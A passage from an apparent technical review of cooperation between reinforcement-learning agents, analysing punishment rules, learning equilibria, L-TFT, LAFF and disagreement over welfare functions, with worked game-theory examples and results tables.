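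Both lists also omit the Nash formula's condition that neither agent may end up below its disagreement value. Without it, an outcome in which both agents lose can score well, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Suppose the principals estimate the disagreement point from learners that cooperate with each other in 60% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that d = (−1.4, −1.4). Mutual cooperation then scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while mutual defection scores (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36, so a program that maximised the formula as printed would choose mutual defection.

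### Three switching rules

The first of Clifton's example rules compares the partner's action with the one its cooperative policy prescribes:

χ = 1 if a2(t) ≠ c2(o2(t))

Clifton refers to approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) for this rule, but taken literally it describes the grim-trigger agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich used as a comparison, which scored 2 points in the Coin Game where amTFT scored 63. To get amTFT, one has to add up the partner's estimated gains from deviating, D, since the last punishment:

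χ = 1 if the sum of D exceeds a threshold T

The two rules agree if T is zero and every departure from c2 benefits the partner, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In other games, the first rule also punishes a partner for harmless or even generous departures.

The first rule could work better in Clifton's scheme than it did in the Coin Game, where the grim-trigger agent judged its partner by a cooperative policy it had computed itself. Principals who choose c1 and c2 together can instead give each agent an exact copy of its partner's policy. The policies are also deterministic, which makes deviations easier to detect because c2 allows only one action for each observation. If c2 were stochastic, a single action would often be inconclusive, and the agent would need a statistical test over many steps.

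The second rule looks at the agent's own average reward:

χ = 1 if (r1(1) + … + r1(t))/t < V1(c1, c2) − κ(t)

where κ(t) is a positive margin for bad luck. The left side is an average per step, so V1 has to be one too. If V1 were a discounted total, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be worth −25 with γ = 0.96. The average can never fall below −3, so the rule would never detect anything. Peysakhovich and Lerer avoid the problem by defining value as the long-run average reward.

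Their agent follows this rule exactly, with a margin of

κ = α · (average reward with a cooperator − average reward with a defector)

where α lies between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two averages are −1 and −3, so α = ¼ gives a margin of 0.5.

Rewards can fluctuate more early in a game, so Peysakhovich and Lerer simulate many cooperative games and, at each step, replace the average for a cooperative partner with a low percentile of the simulated rewards. In their fishing game, they use the 10th percentile and α = 0.05. They prove that a partner that keeps the agent's reward below a fixed threshold in the long run earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof requires each pair of policies to have the same long-run average reward from every starting state, which excludes games in which one early theft can decide the outcome.

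The third rule uses a trained detector:

χ = 1 if P(c2 | H1(t)) < 1 − δ(t)

Here P is the probability that the partner is following c2, given what the agent has seen, and δ(t) lies between 0 and 1. P depends on how common cooperators are. Suppose a history is four times as likely to come from a defector as from a cooperator. Then P is 0.2 if half of all partners cooperate and 0.69 if nine in ten do. With δ = ½, the agent should punish in the first case but not in the second. A detector trained on equal numbers of cooperators and defectors would therefore punish too readily in a mostly cooperative population.

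Clifton cites Wang and colleagues for this rule, but their agent's response is graded, which a function that returns only 0 or 1 cannot represent. Baumann (2022) also favours a graded response in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that full cooperation is often hard to reach, while partial cooperation may be feasible and still much better than none.

### When grim trigger is an equilibrium

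The harshest punishment policy gives the partner as little as possible, even if the partner responds as well as it can. Agent 1's version is

m1 = argmin over π1 of [ max over π2 of V2(π1, π2) ]

Two agents that play grim trigger with this punishment are not necessarily in a Nash equilibrium even if each can see the other's observations and actions, although Clifton says they are.

In a repeated game, let v be agent 2's average reward per round under the agreement, b the most it can get in one round by deviating, and p its punishment value. By deviating, it gains b − v once and then loses at least v − p in every later round. When b is greater than p, it therefore has no reason to deviate if

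γ ≥ (b − v)/(b − p)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this again requires a γ of at least ½. With γ = 0.4, each agent would do better to defect immediately, even though each could see everything the other did. For the agreement to hold, an agent that can gain by deviating must therefore be patient enough, and the agreement must be worth more to it than its punishment value. If v is no greater than p, the right-hand side is at least 1, and no discount factor below 1 satisfies the inequality.

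In a stochastic game, the corresponding condition has to hold in every state that cooperative play can reach, because a single deviation may make it impossible to punish the agent that deviated.

A Nash equilibrium also does not require the punisher to benefit from punishing. In the agenda's version of Chicken, both players get 0 if they cooperate, a lone defector gets 1 and its partner −1, and both get −10 if they both defect. An agent can hold its partner to −1 per round by always defecting, so permanent punishment sustains cooperation if γ is at least ½, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the partner keeps defecting too, the punisher gets −10 per round and would do better to cooperate and get −1. The threat is therefore credible only if the punisher is committed to it. A principal can make this commitment by deploying an agent with a fixed policy, provided it cannot easily withdraw or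 retrain the agent.

Commitment makes mistakes more harmful. If agent 1 wrongly detects a deviation in Chicken and starts to punish, agent 2 detects a real departure from c1 and starts to punish as well. Both then get −10 in every round from then on. The same mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers each agent's payoff by one point per round.

Stastny and colleagues' definition of a norm allows a more careful rule, which can depend on the whole history and so could treat a justified punishment as compliance. Agent 2 would still have to work out that agent 1 believed it was responding to a deviation.

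Their definition is broader than Clifton's in other ways. A norm can include a set of compliant policies, so two routes to the same coin can both count as cooperation. The policies can depend on the past and randomise, which makes turn-taking possible. The definition does not mention a welfare function, and any equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to some norm. In one of their example norms, for Bach or Stravinsky, both agents always choose B, even after a deviation. An agent that switches to S gets nothing until it switches back, so the norm needs no separate punishment.

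### Agreements that no threat can enforce

Because the utilitarian function ignores the disagreement point, it can select an outcome that leaves one agent below its punishment value, as it did in Munoz de Cote and Littman's grid game. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if agent 1 gets 2 instead of 0 when it alone defects. The largest total then comes from agent 1 always defecting and agent 2 always cooperating, which gives 2 − 3 = −1 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Agent 2 would get −3 per round under this agreement but could get −2 by defecting. Agent 1 cannot deter it from doing so, because the harshest punishment available is to defect forever, and agent 1 already does that under the agreement.

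The problem cannot arise in a symmetric two-action game that meets the formal definition of a social dilemma, because mutual cooperation then gives the highest total payoff and each agent prefers it to any outcome in which the other agent defects.

Principals could instead maximise the agents' total value among outcomes that give each agent more than its punishment value. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 might defect alone in 40% of rounds and both agents cooperate in the rest, which gives average values of (0.2, −1.8). At 50%, agent 2 gets only its punishment value of −2 and no longer has a reason to comply. The total rises as agent 1 defects more often, so this rule leaves agent 2 with barely more than −2. Such an agreement is enforceable only if agent 2 is very patient, and its principal may well consider it unfair.

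The other three solutions avoid the problem if each agent gains from the agreement and has a disagreement value at least as high as its punishment value. Principals who estimate the disagreement point from independent learners should check the second condition separately, since poor learners may get less than an agent could guarantee itself.

### Missed defections and false alarms

Clifton leaves open how cooperation deteriorates as agents see less of each other's behaviour. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple answer for grim trigger. Suppose an agent notices each defection with probability q and never raises a false alarm. By defecting once, its partner gains one point now and risks losing one point in every later round, so the threat works if

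q · γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1, or q ≥ (1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.6, the agent has to notice two thirds of defections, but with γ = 0.96 it only has to notice about one in 24. Very patient agents can therefore keep an agreement even if they miss most defections, as long as the punishment is permanent.

Shorter punishments require either more patience or better detection. If the agent notices every defection and punishes for two rounds, the partner loses γ + γ² points, which is at least 1 if γ is about 0.62 or more. If the agent notices only a fraction q of defections, q(γ + γ²) must be at least 1. With γ = 0.96, the agent must then notice about 53% of defections instead of 4%.

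False alarms are a reason to prefer shorter punishments. If the agents' rules together produce a false alarm in 1% of cooperative rounds, permanent punishment starts after 100 rounds on average. The table compares permanent punishment with shorter ones.

| Length of punishment | Defections the agent must notice (γ = 0.96) | Long-run share of rounds lost to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **2 rounds** | 53% | 2% |
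| **5 rounds** | 23% | 5% |
| **10 rounds** | 12% | 9% |
| **Permanent** | 4% | 100% |

The middle column assumes no false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, each figure rises by about two percentage points, because a cooperating partner also risks punishment and so has less to lose by defecting.

A designer cannot choose q and the false-alarm rate independently, because a stricter threshold raises both. Short punishments can be enough if the detector is good, but a designer with a poor detector may have to choose between a threat too weak to deter deviations and one that eventually destroys cooperation.

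### Reservations and assumptions

Clifton calls grim trigger "intuitively an extremely dangerous strategy for promoting cooperation" and notes that it did poorly in studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Clifton suggests training more forgiving punishment policies, similar to tit-for-tat, and deploying one at random so that a partner cannot exploit a known weakness.

Choosing at random between a two-round punishment and grim trigger can deter a partner that the two-round punishment alone would not. With γ = 0.6, the partner gains 0.04 points each time it defects and is then punished for two rounds. If it repeats this forever, its discounted gain is about 0.05. If it defects against grim trigger, it loses 0.5. When the principal deploys grim trigger one time in ten, the expected loss slightly exceeds the expected gain, so the partner does better to cooperate. In the other nine cases,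 a false alarm does no lasting damage. This works only if the partner knows the odds and cannot tell which version it is facing.

The scheme assumes only two agents. With three, an agent whose reward drops may not know which of the others caused it, and punishing one may harm the other. Two agents might also form a coalition against the third, and Clifton lists coalitional games as an open problem.

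The scheme also assumes that the principals know each other's reward functions and settle everything before deployment. All four welfare functions depend on both agents' values, so a principal that does not know the other's rewards cannot compute the cooperative policies or check that the proposed ones are optimal. Stastny and colleagues point out that the principals may not have identical simulators either.

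Different simulators can cause conflict even if the principals agree on the welfare function and report honestly. Suppose both choose the Nash function for the Bach or Stravinsky game, with d = (0, 0). Principal 1's simulator has the usual payoffs, so its agent expects to choose B or S by a shared coin toss. Principal 2's simulator wrongly values B at 0 for agent 2, so its agent always chooses S. The agents then mismatch in half the rounds and average (1, 1) instead of (3, 1.5), and under the first switching rule each detects a deviation by the other. *Collaborative game specification*, a March 2021 working paper by Clifton published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about how bargainers can arrive at a common model.

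## Agents that go on learning after deployment, 2020

The scheme in Clifton's agenda assumes that the principals train both policies in a simulator and never change them afterwards. If the simulator differs from the real environment, or the environment changes, the agents will have to keep learning after deployment. A principal then controls its agent's behaviour only through the learning algorithm, which turns experience into new policies.

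Continued learning also makes deviations harder to recognise. With fixed policies, an agent can compare its partner's action with the one that c2 prescribes. A learner's policy keeps changing, and it has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. An early defection might be such an experiment, or the first sign that the partner is learning to exploit the agent.

### A game between learning algorithms

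Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, treated the choice of algorithm as a game in its own right, which Clifton and Riché call the learning game. The principals simultaneously submit learning algorithms σ1 and σ2. Each algorithm maps the history so far to the agent's next policy, and each principal's payoff is its agent's long-run average reward. The game that the agents themselves play is the base game. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither principal can do better by submitting a different one:

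V1(σ1′, σ2) ≤ V1(σ1, σ2) for every σ1′, and V2(σ1, σ2′) ≤ V2(σ1, σ2) for every σ2′

Two algorithms can converge to a Nash equilibrium of the base game without forming a learning equilibrium. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, for example, two independent learners may settle on either B or S, but agent 2's principal can ensure they settle on S by submitting an agent that always plays S.

Brafman and Tennenholtz require the algorithms to be in equilibrium in every game of a given class, although the agents do not initially know which game they are playing. In their construction for matrix games with k actions per player, the agents first spend k² rounds trying every combination of actions. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the game and play it. If one agent refuses to explore, the other starts punishing it without yet knowing all the payoffs. The punisher assumes that every untried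 combination gives the deviator nothing, plays the strategy that would hurt the deviator most under that assumption, and updates its payoff table as it sees new payoffs. The deviator's average payoff soon falls to about its security value or less.

They also describe a version that maximises the agents' total payoff. In games like the modified Prisoner's Dilemma above, where no threat can enforce the largest total, such an equilibrium would need payments between the agents.

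The construction works only if the agents see each other's rewards. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look identical to player 1:

| Player 1's action, player 2's action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward in game 1 | Player 2's reward in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first, first** | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| **first, second** | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| **second, first** | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| **second, second** | 1 | 500 | 10 |

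In game 1, player 2 always does better with its second action, and the only equilibrium gives payoffs of (1, 500). In game 2, player 2 always does better with its first action, and the only equilibrium gives (6, 9). If two algorithms reached the equilibrium in each game, player 2 could behave in game 2 as it would in game 1. Both players would then settle on their second actions, and player 2 would get 10 instead of 9. A principal can therefore gain from hiding its rewards even if nobody asks it to report them.

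A learning game usually has many equilibria, so the principals still need a way to choose among them. Clifton and Riché define a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium as one that also maximises an agreed welfare function w. The principals can agree on w before they know the environment, then let their agents learn which policies maximise it.

### Alternating blocks of learning and play

Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a draft from June 2020, gives a theorem on how to construct such an equilibrium. It assumes perfect policy monitoring, which means each agent can check whether its partner's actions match those of the agreed learning algorithm.

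The construction divides time into blocks. In block b, an agent learns for M(b) steps and then plays what it has learned for N(b) steps. If its partner complied throughout the previous block, the agent learns and plays the policy that maximises the welfare function w. If the partner deviated at any point, the agent learns and plays a policy that keeps the partner's payoff low. Punishment lasts for one block, and the agent then cooperates again.

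Clifton and Riché chose limited punishment because it is more forgiving than grim trigger. But an agent with only one block to punish in must learn the punishment policy quickly and apply it for long enough to have an effect. Their proof is meant to show that a partner punished in a share s of blocks ends up with

V2(cooperation) − s · [V2(cooperation) − V2(punishment)]

so that it never gains by deviating.

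However, one block of punishment is not always enough to deter defection. Suppose a lone defector in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0.5 instead of 0, and successive blocks are about equally long. A partner can defect throughout one block, accept punishment throughout the next, and repeat. It then averages (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75, better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. The proof does not account for this strategy because it assumes that the partner gets only its cooperative value in every block in which the agent cooperates. With the usual payoff of 0, the partner would average −1, the same as by cooperating.

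Longer punishment closes the gap. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, had already worked out how much is enough. If a player's value is Vd when it defects on cooperators, Vc under cooperation and Vr under retaliation, the others should retaliate for

K = (Vd − Vc)/(Vc − Vr), rounded up

repetitions of the game. In the example, K is 1.5 rounded up to 2, and the partner's average falls to (0.5 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −1.17.

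Their algorithm learns these values while playing repeated stochastic games that are symmetric between the players. In tests on matrix games and small grids, two kinds of selfish learner never scored more against the algorithm than it scored against a copy of itself. But it stores its values in tables, and the agents have to tell each other when they are exploring so that none of them mistakes exploration for defection. It is also restricted to symmetric games, and Jacq and colleagues note that some classes of asymmetric games have no learning equilibrium.

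### Which assumptions neural networks strain

Several assumptions in the June theorem are hard to meet with deep reinforcement learning. To check a neural network's every action against the agreed algorithm, an agent would need to know the network's initial parameters, the data it learned from and any random numbers it used. Competing companies may not want to share these.

The theorem also requires the stochastic game to be uniformly ergodic. Roughly, the effect of the starting state must fade at a steady rate whatever policies the agents follow, so no action can have permanent consequences. Clifton and Riché call this assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important obstacle to applying the framework to real agents.

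Two other assumptions concern the speed of learning. The first is that the values of the learned policies approach their true values at a polynomial rate, and Clifton and Riché cite theoretical results on deep Q-learning to support it. The second is that the most a partner can get above its punishment value shrinks by a constant factor from block to block. If an estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, halving it takes four times as much data, and halving it in each of ten successive blocks would take about a million times as much.

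Finally, the theorem guarantees only a local maximum of w, a policy profile that no small change improves, and it assumes that every such maximum gives both agents more than punishment would. Training a large network may lead to many different local maxima, and a single one that gives either agent too little would violate this assumption. The other assumptions are milder. Rewards must have an upper limit, the distributions of states must satisfy a technical condition, and learning must take up a vanishing share of the total time.

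### Learning tit-for-tat

In the October 2020 version of their work, Clifton and Riché dropped perfect policy monitoring and left out the theorem. Their agents see the state and each other's actions and rewards, but not each other's networks. The resulting method, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), has four parts that all keep learning during play:

1. A cooperative network learns from the sum of both rewards, which standard Q-learning can optimise directly.
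2. A punishing network learns from the negative of the partner's reward.
3. A model of a cooperative partner predicts what the partner would do if it were also learning to maximise the sum.
4. A flexible model learns to predict the partner's actions from the state, whatever the partner's aims.

The agents explore by choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the reward the network predicts for that action and τ is the temperature. At a high temperature, the agent chooses almost at random. As τ falls, it increasingly chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The cooperative model assumes that the partner uses the same learning method and differs only in its initial temperature. The agent estimates that temperature by trying several values and keeping the one that best fits the partner's moves.

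After each episode of 20 steps, the agent records the log probability that each of the two models gave to each recent move. It then uses a bootstrap test to check whether the difference between the models could be due to chance. It repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, from each model's list and subtracts the flexible model's average from the cooperative model's. It finds the value below which a fraction q of these differences lie, and averages it with the values from earlier episodes. If the result is negative, the agent concludes that its partner is defecting and punishes it for one episode.

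A higher cutoff q makes the agent more tolerant. Suppose a partner has defected twice in its last 20 moves, and the probability of defection is 1% under the cooperative model and 10% under the flexible model. About two thirds of the resampled differences are then negative. If we ignore the averaging over episodes, an agent with q = 0.55 punishes the partner, while agents with q = 0.75 or 0.95 do not.

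When an agent punishes, it announces this to its partner. The partner then keeps playing its cooperative policy, does not punish back and ignores what it observes during the episode. This prevents a false alarm from starting endless mutual retaliation. But the partner cannot check whether the announcement is justified. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a dishonest agent could claim to be punishing in every episode and get 0 per round while its partner got −3. Clifton and Riché did not test such an agent.

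### Results in two games

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT with q = 0.95 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, with ten runs for each pairing. Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both games.

L-TFT punished a learner trained only on its own reward, as intended, but earned little itself. In the June experiments, which used a different learning method, both players ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The threat of punishment therefore gives a principal a reason not to deploy a selfish learner, but it did not teach the selfish learner to cooperate, whereas amTFT had done so in the Coin Game. L-TFT probably failed because it punishes in the episode after the defection, and a learner that sees only the previous round's actions can hardly connect the punishment to the defection.

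The third opponent, which Clifton and Riché call Exploiter, runs a copy of L-TFT's test on its own behaviour. It cooperates when it predicts that the test would detect a defection and acts selfishly otherwise. Even when Exploiter knew the correct cutoff, play converged to cooperation. As the temperature falls, cooperative behaviour becomes more predictable, which probably makes it harder to disguise a defection as exploration.

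Clifton and Riché acknowledge in the June draft that these results took a fair amount of tuning. Networks that became too confident in one action destabilised the test. In the Coin Game, a cooperative partner could look like a defector when there were two equally good routes to a coin, so the October version treats actions with similar predicted rewards as equally good. A partner that pursued the same welfare function with a different learning algorithm might still fail the test.

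### Choosing the cutoff

A principal usually will not know the cutoff in the other principal's agent. Clifton and Riché therefore studied a learning game in which the first principal chooses q for its L-TFT agent, and the second chooses both an agent, L-TFT or Exploiter, and a value of q. The table gives average rewards per step over the first 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma for four of the second principal's six options, with the first principal's reward listed first.

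| | L-TFT, 0.55 | L-TFT, 0.95 | Exploiter, 0.75 | Exploiter, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L-TFT, 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.06, −1.43 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **L-TFT, 0.75** | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| **L-TFT, 0.95** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 | −1.41, −0.98 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the first principal chooses the tolerant cutoff of 0.95, the second does best with Exploiter 0.95. The first then prefers the strict cutoff of 0.55, the second switches to L-TFT 0.55, and the first returns to 0.95.

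In equilibrium, both principals randomise so that the other is indifferent. Let y be the probability that the second principal chooses L-TFT 0.55 rather than Exploiter 0.95. The first principal is indifferent between its two cutoffs if

−1.28y − 0.91(1 − y) = −1.21y − 1.41(1 − y)

which gives y = 50/57, or about 0.88. Let x be the probability that the first principal chooses 0.55. The second is indifferent if

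−1.20x − 1.06(1 − x) = −1.81x − 0.98(1 − x)

so x = 8/69, or about 0.12, and the first principal chooses 0.95 with probability 0.88. The expected rewards are −1.23 for the first principal and −1.08 for the second, compared with −1 each for full cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

These probabilities are much less certain than they look, because the equilibrium depends on two small differences between figures in the table. Against L-TFT 0.55, the first principal gets 0.07 more with a cutoff of 0.95 than with 0.55. Against L-TFT 0.95, the second gets 0.08 more with Exploiter 0.95 than with L-TFT 0.55. Each figure has a standard error of up to 0.1, so the difference between two independent figures can have a standard error of up to 0.14. Exploiter 0.75 is also within 0.0002 of being another best reply for the second principal.

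The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric, so an agent's average payoff should not depend on which principal deploys it. Yet L-TFT 0.95 averaged −1.21 against L-TFT 0.55 when the first principal deployed it and −1.38 when the second did, which shows how large the noise in the table is. The mean of the two is about −1.30, which is worse than the −1.24 that L-TFT 0.55 averages against itself. With that mean, L-TFT 0.55 is the better reply to L-TFT 0.55, and both principals choosing it is an equilibrium without randomising.

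The strict cutoff is also the first principal's best choice against all of the second principal's options except L-TFT 0.55. This is partly because, under the announcement rule, a strict agent that wrongly punishes a cooperative partner collects the reward for defecting and the partner does not respond. Principals therefore have an incentive to build agents that are quick to punish.

The advantage does not last. For every pairing in this learning game, rewards over the final ten episodes were within 0.03 of −1. If principals care only about long-run averages, as in the definition of learning equilibrium, all of these choices are about equally good. The experiments therefore support long-run cooperation among a few algorithms in two small games, with some exploitation during learning. They do not establish a learning equilibrium, which would have to hold against every algorithm a principal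 could submit.

### Learners that are hard to exploit

Later researchers sought guarantees that cover more kinds of partner. They usually measure a learner by its regret, the difference between a benchmark and what the learner earned. The standard benchmark holds the partner's moves fixed, which is misleading when the partner reacts. Suppose an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and gets −100. If the partner's moves stayed the same, defecting every time would have earned 0, so the agent has a regret of 100. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and the agent would have got −198. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define a measure of regret that accounts for such reactions, and report that learners that minimise it find better cooperative outcomes in games like the Stag Hunt.

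Low regret can make an agent easy to exploit. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which a player gets 0.25 if it yields to an aggressive partner and 0 if neither yields. A learner that adapts to its partner will yield to one that is always aggressive, so the other principal has a reason to deploy such an agent, which then gets 1. If the players took turns yielding, each would average 0.625.

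The algorithm LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) tries a series of strategies, starting with those that could earn the most. It may learn a best response to its partner, push for a one-sided bargain, enforce the egalitarian solution with limited punishments, or play safe. It switches to the next strategy when its average reward falls clearly below what the current one should earn. If its best response earns less than a fairness threshold, it stops adapting and enforces the egalitarian solution.

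DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's average regret goes to zero against three broad classes of partner, with some restrictions: partners with a fixed strategy and a short memory, partners that learn a best response, and unpredictable adversaries. They also prove that a bully does not benefit from bullying LAFF. These theoretical guarantees are stronger than L-TFT's, but they apply to repeated matrix games with known payoffs and a shared random signal, not to neural networks in stochastic games.

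In a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games, LAFF formed a learning equilibrium with itself, with average rewards of 0.77 and 0.74. A principal facing LAFF in the second position would have lost only 0.01 by choosing another algorithm, M-Qubed. A bully paired with an ordinary Q-learner was also an equilibrium, with 0.91 for the bully and at most 0.68 for the learner. If both principals chose the bully, they would get only 0.48 and 0.44. LAFF's regret grew steadily in three of the games, possibly because its tests for switching strategies were hard to tune.

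Some restriction on the class of partners seems unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) uses a partner that plays at random until the learner has kept to one strategy for an improbably long time. A learner whose behaviour never settles will probably never discover that cooperation was possible. There is also a computational limit. According to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), an efficient learning algorithm that no partner could manipulate in any game would also efficiently approximate Nash equilibria of two-player matrix games, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do that.

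DiGiovanni and Tewari warn that LAFF's fixed fairness threshold may prevent it from cooperating with algorithms that follow other intuitively fair standards. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, for example, a partner that insists on the utilitarian outcome leaves agent 2 with less than its egalitarian share. An agent like LAFF would treat that partner as a bully, even if the partner's principal had chosen the utilitarian rule in good faith.

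## When the two designers choose different welfare functions, 2021 onwards

An agent with a fixed idea of fairness can mistake a partner with a different idea of fairness for one trying to exploit it. Stastny and colleagues call the underlying problem normative disagreement, in which the principals build their agents around different but defensible welfare functions.

In a working draft from March 2021, Stastny and colleagues compare such agents to the parties in a house sale that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1956. A buyer's agent who cannot pay more than $16,000 will get the house at that price if the seller knows about the limit. But if the seller has also committed to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Training can have the same effect as these commitments, because it fixes how a policy weighs one side's interests against the other's.

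Some demands are still unreasonable. In a game with two equilibria, worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), agent 2 prefers the second. But swapping the payoffs of the first gives (10, 15), which is better for both agents than (1, 11). A welfare function that treats the agents alike and always prefers an outcome that is better for both must therefore choose the first. This argument does not settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2) in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, because neither outcome is better for both agents than the other, even after a swap.

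### The asymmetric Coin Game

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a combination of compliant policies, a test for deviations and punishment policies. In Bach or Stravinsky, "always choose B" and "always choose S" are different norms, so two agents can each comply with their own norm and still get nothing. But neither agent gains by mismatching, so neither is tempted to defect. To study disagreement and temptation together, Stastny and colleagues built an asymmetric version of the Coin Game. A red and a blue player move on a grid where two coins appear at the same time. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it, and that player can do so alone.

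Total reward is highest if the players always collect the Cooperation coin, but one player then benefits more than the other. A welfare function that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a Disagreement coin, which a utilitarian partner would regard as defection.

### The experiments

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, and the original and asymmetric Coin Games. They used either amTFT, with a choice of welfare function, or opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its own policy changes what its partner learns.

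The amTFT agents maximised either the sum of rewards or the sum minus a penalty for inequality:

V1 + V2 − β · (average gap between the agents' smoothed past rewards)

Without the smoothing, always choosing B in Bach or Stravinsky scores 5 − 3β per round and always choosing S scores 4, so S scores higher once β exceeds ⅓. Stastny and colleagues chose these two functions largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them, not because they are especially compelling.

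The working draft gives the average rewards per round in Bach or Stravinsky over 40 training runs:

| Pairing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both utilitarian, trained together** | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| **Both utilitarian, trained separately** | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| **Both inequity-averse, trained together** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Both inequity-averse, trained separately** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **One utilitarian, one inequity-averse** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
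| **Opponent shaping, trained together** | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| **Opponent shaping, trained separately** | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Separate training does little harm if the agents share a welfare function, but if they don't, they get nothing, whichever agent holds which function. When agent 1 is inequity-averse and agent 2 is utilitarian, each chooses the option the other prefers, so they still mismatch every time.

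The opponent-shaping agents have no explicit welfare function, but some runs settled on always B, others on always S, and others on alternation. When agents from different runs played each other, their payoffs averaged (1.30, 0.70), about what each could have guaranteed itself by randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained the same way cooperated with partners from other runs.

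In Bach or Stravinsky, amTFT does not treat the mismatch as defection. If agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses S, agent 2 gets 0 instead of 1, so its debit is negative. Agent 1 therefore does not punish agent 2 and keeps choosing B. In the asymmetric Coin Game, however, the agents classified some of their partners' well-intentioned moves as defection and punished them.

These results show what happens when the welfare functions clearly differ, but they don't measure how often separately built agents would disagree. Stastny and colleagues discarded the utilitarian runs in Bach or Stravinsky that learned to choose S, and they tuned the training settings for performance in self-play.

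### Scoring success without choosing a side

Comparing games requires a common measure, but choosing one welfare function as the measure would prejudge the dispute. Stastny and colleagues therefore score a policy profile by whichever of the competing functions rates it higher:

score(π) = max over w of [w(π) − w(πd)] / [highest possible w − w(πd)]

Here πd stands for a failure to cooperate, such as a mismatch in Bach or Stravinsky. Always choosing B and always choosing S both score 1, because B is best under the utilitarian welfare function and S is best under the other. A utilitarian pair that mismatched half the time and chose B otherwise would score about 0.5. The score measures how much welfare the pair wastes, but not which agent got the outcome it preferred.

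By this measure, agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play in the two asymmetric games, and agents with different functions did much worse. The opponent-shaping agents were an exception in the asymmetric Coin Game. Nearly all of them learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, so even those that Stastny and colleagues labelled "utilitarian" did fairly well when paired with the rest.

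The appendix gives the cross-play scores for amTFT agents in the asymmetric Coin Game:

| First agent's functions | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two pairings with different functions score 0.12 and 0.92. The paper does not explain this gap, but the rules of the game suggest a reason. Suppose the first agent gains more from Cooperation coins. If it is utilitarian and its partner is inequity-averse, the partner takes Disagreement coins as compensation and the first agent punishes it. If the functions are swapped, the first agent would tolerate such compensation, but its utilitarian partner never takes any. Neither then has a reason to punish the other, so they can keep collecting Cooperation coins together.

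If this explanation is right, different welfare functions do the most damage when each agent has the one that favours it. This case is also more likely because principals choose the functions. Averaging the two scores, which gives 0.52, would hide the difference between them.

### Changing function before punishing

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms after different histories. Their example extends amTFT from a single welfare function to a set W of acceptable ones. The agent starts with one function from its set and then applies two tests:

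1. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws a new function from W.
2. If the partner seems to be defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The order matters, because it prevents an agent from punishing a partner that only has a different idea of fairness.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no welfare function in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent accepted both functions, and to 0.91 when the first did.

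Longer lists slow the search. If both agents accept the same ten functions and each draws a new one at random after every mismatch, they need ten attempts on average to agree. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving a higher probability to functions that the partner is likely to hold. The designer still has to write the list and program the switching by hand, and a partner whose function is reasonable but not on the list may still look like a defector.

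### Why flexibility can be exploited

The working draft studies a simpler version in which the agents communicate before they play. Each announces the functions it accepts, and they draw one at random from those that both have named. If there are none, each plays its own favourite. In Bach or Stravinsky, the choice between insisting on a favourite and accepting both functions gives these payoffs:

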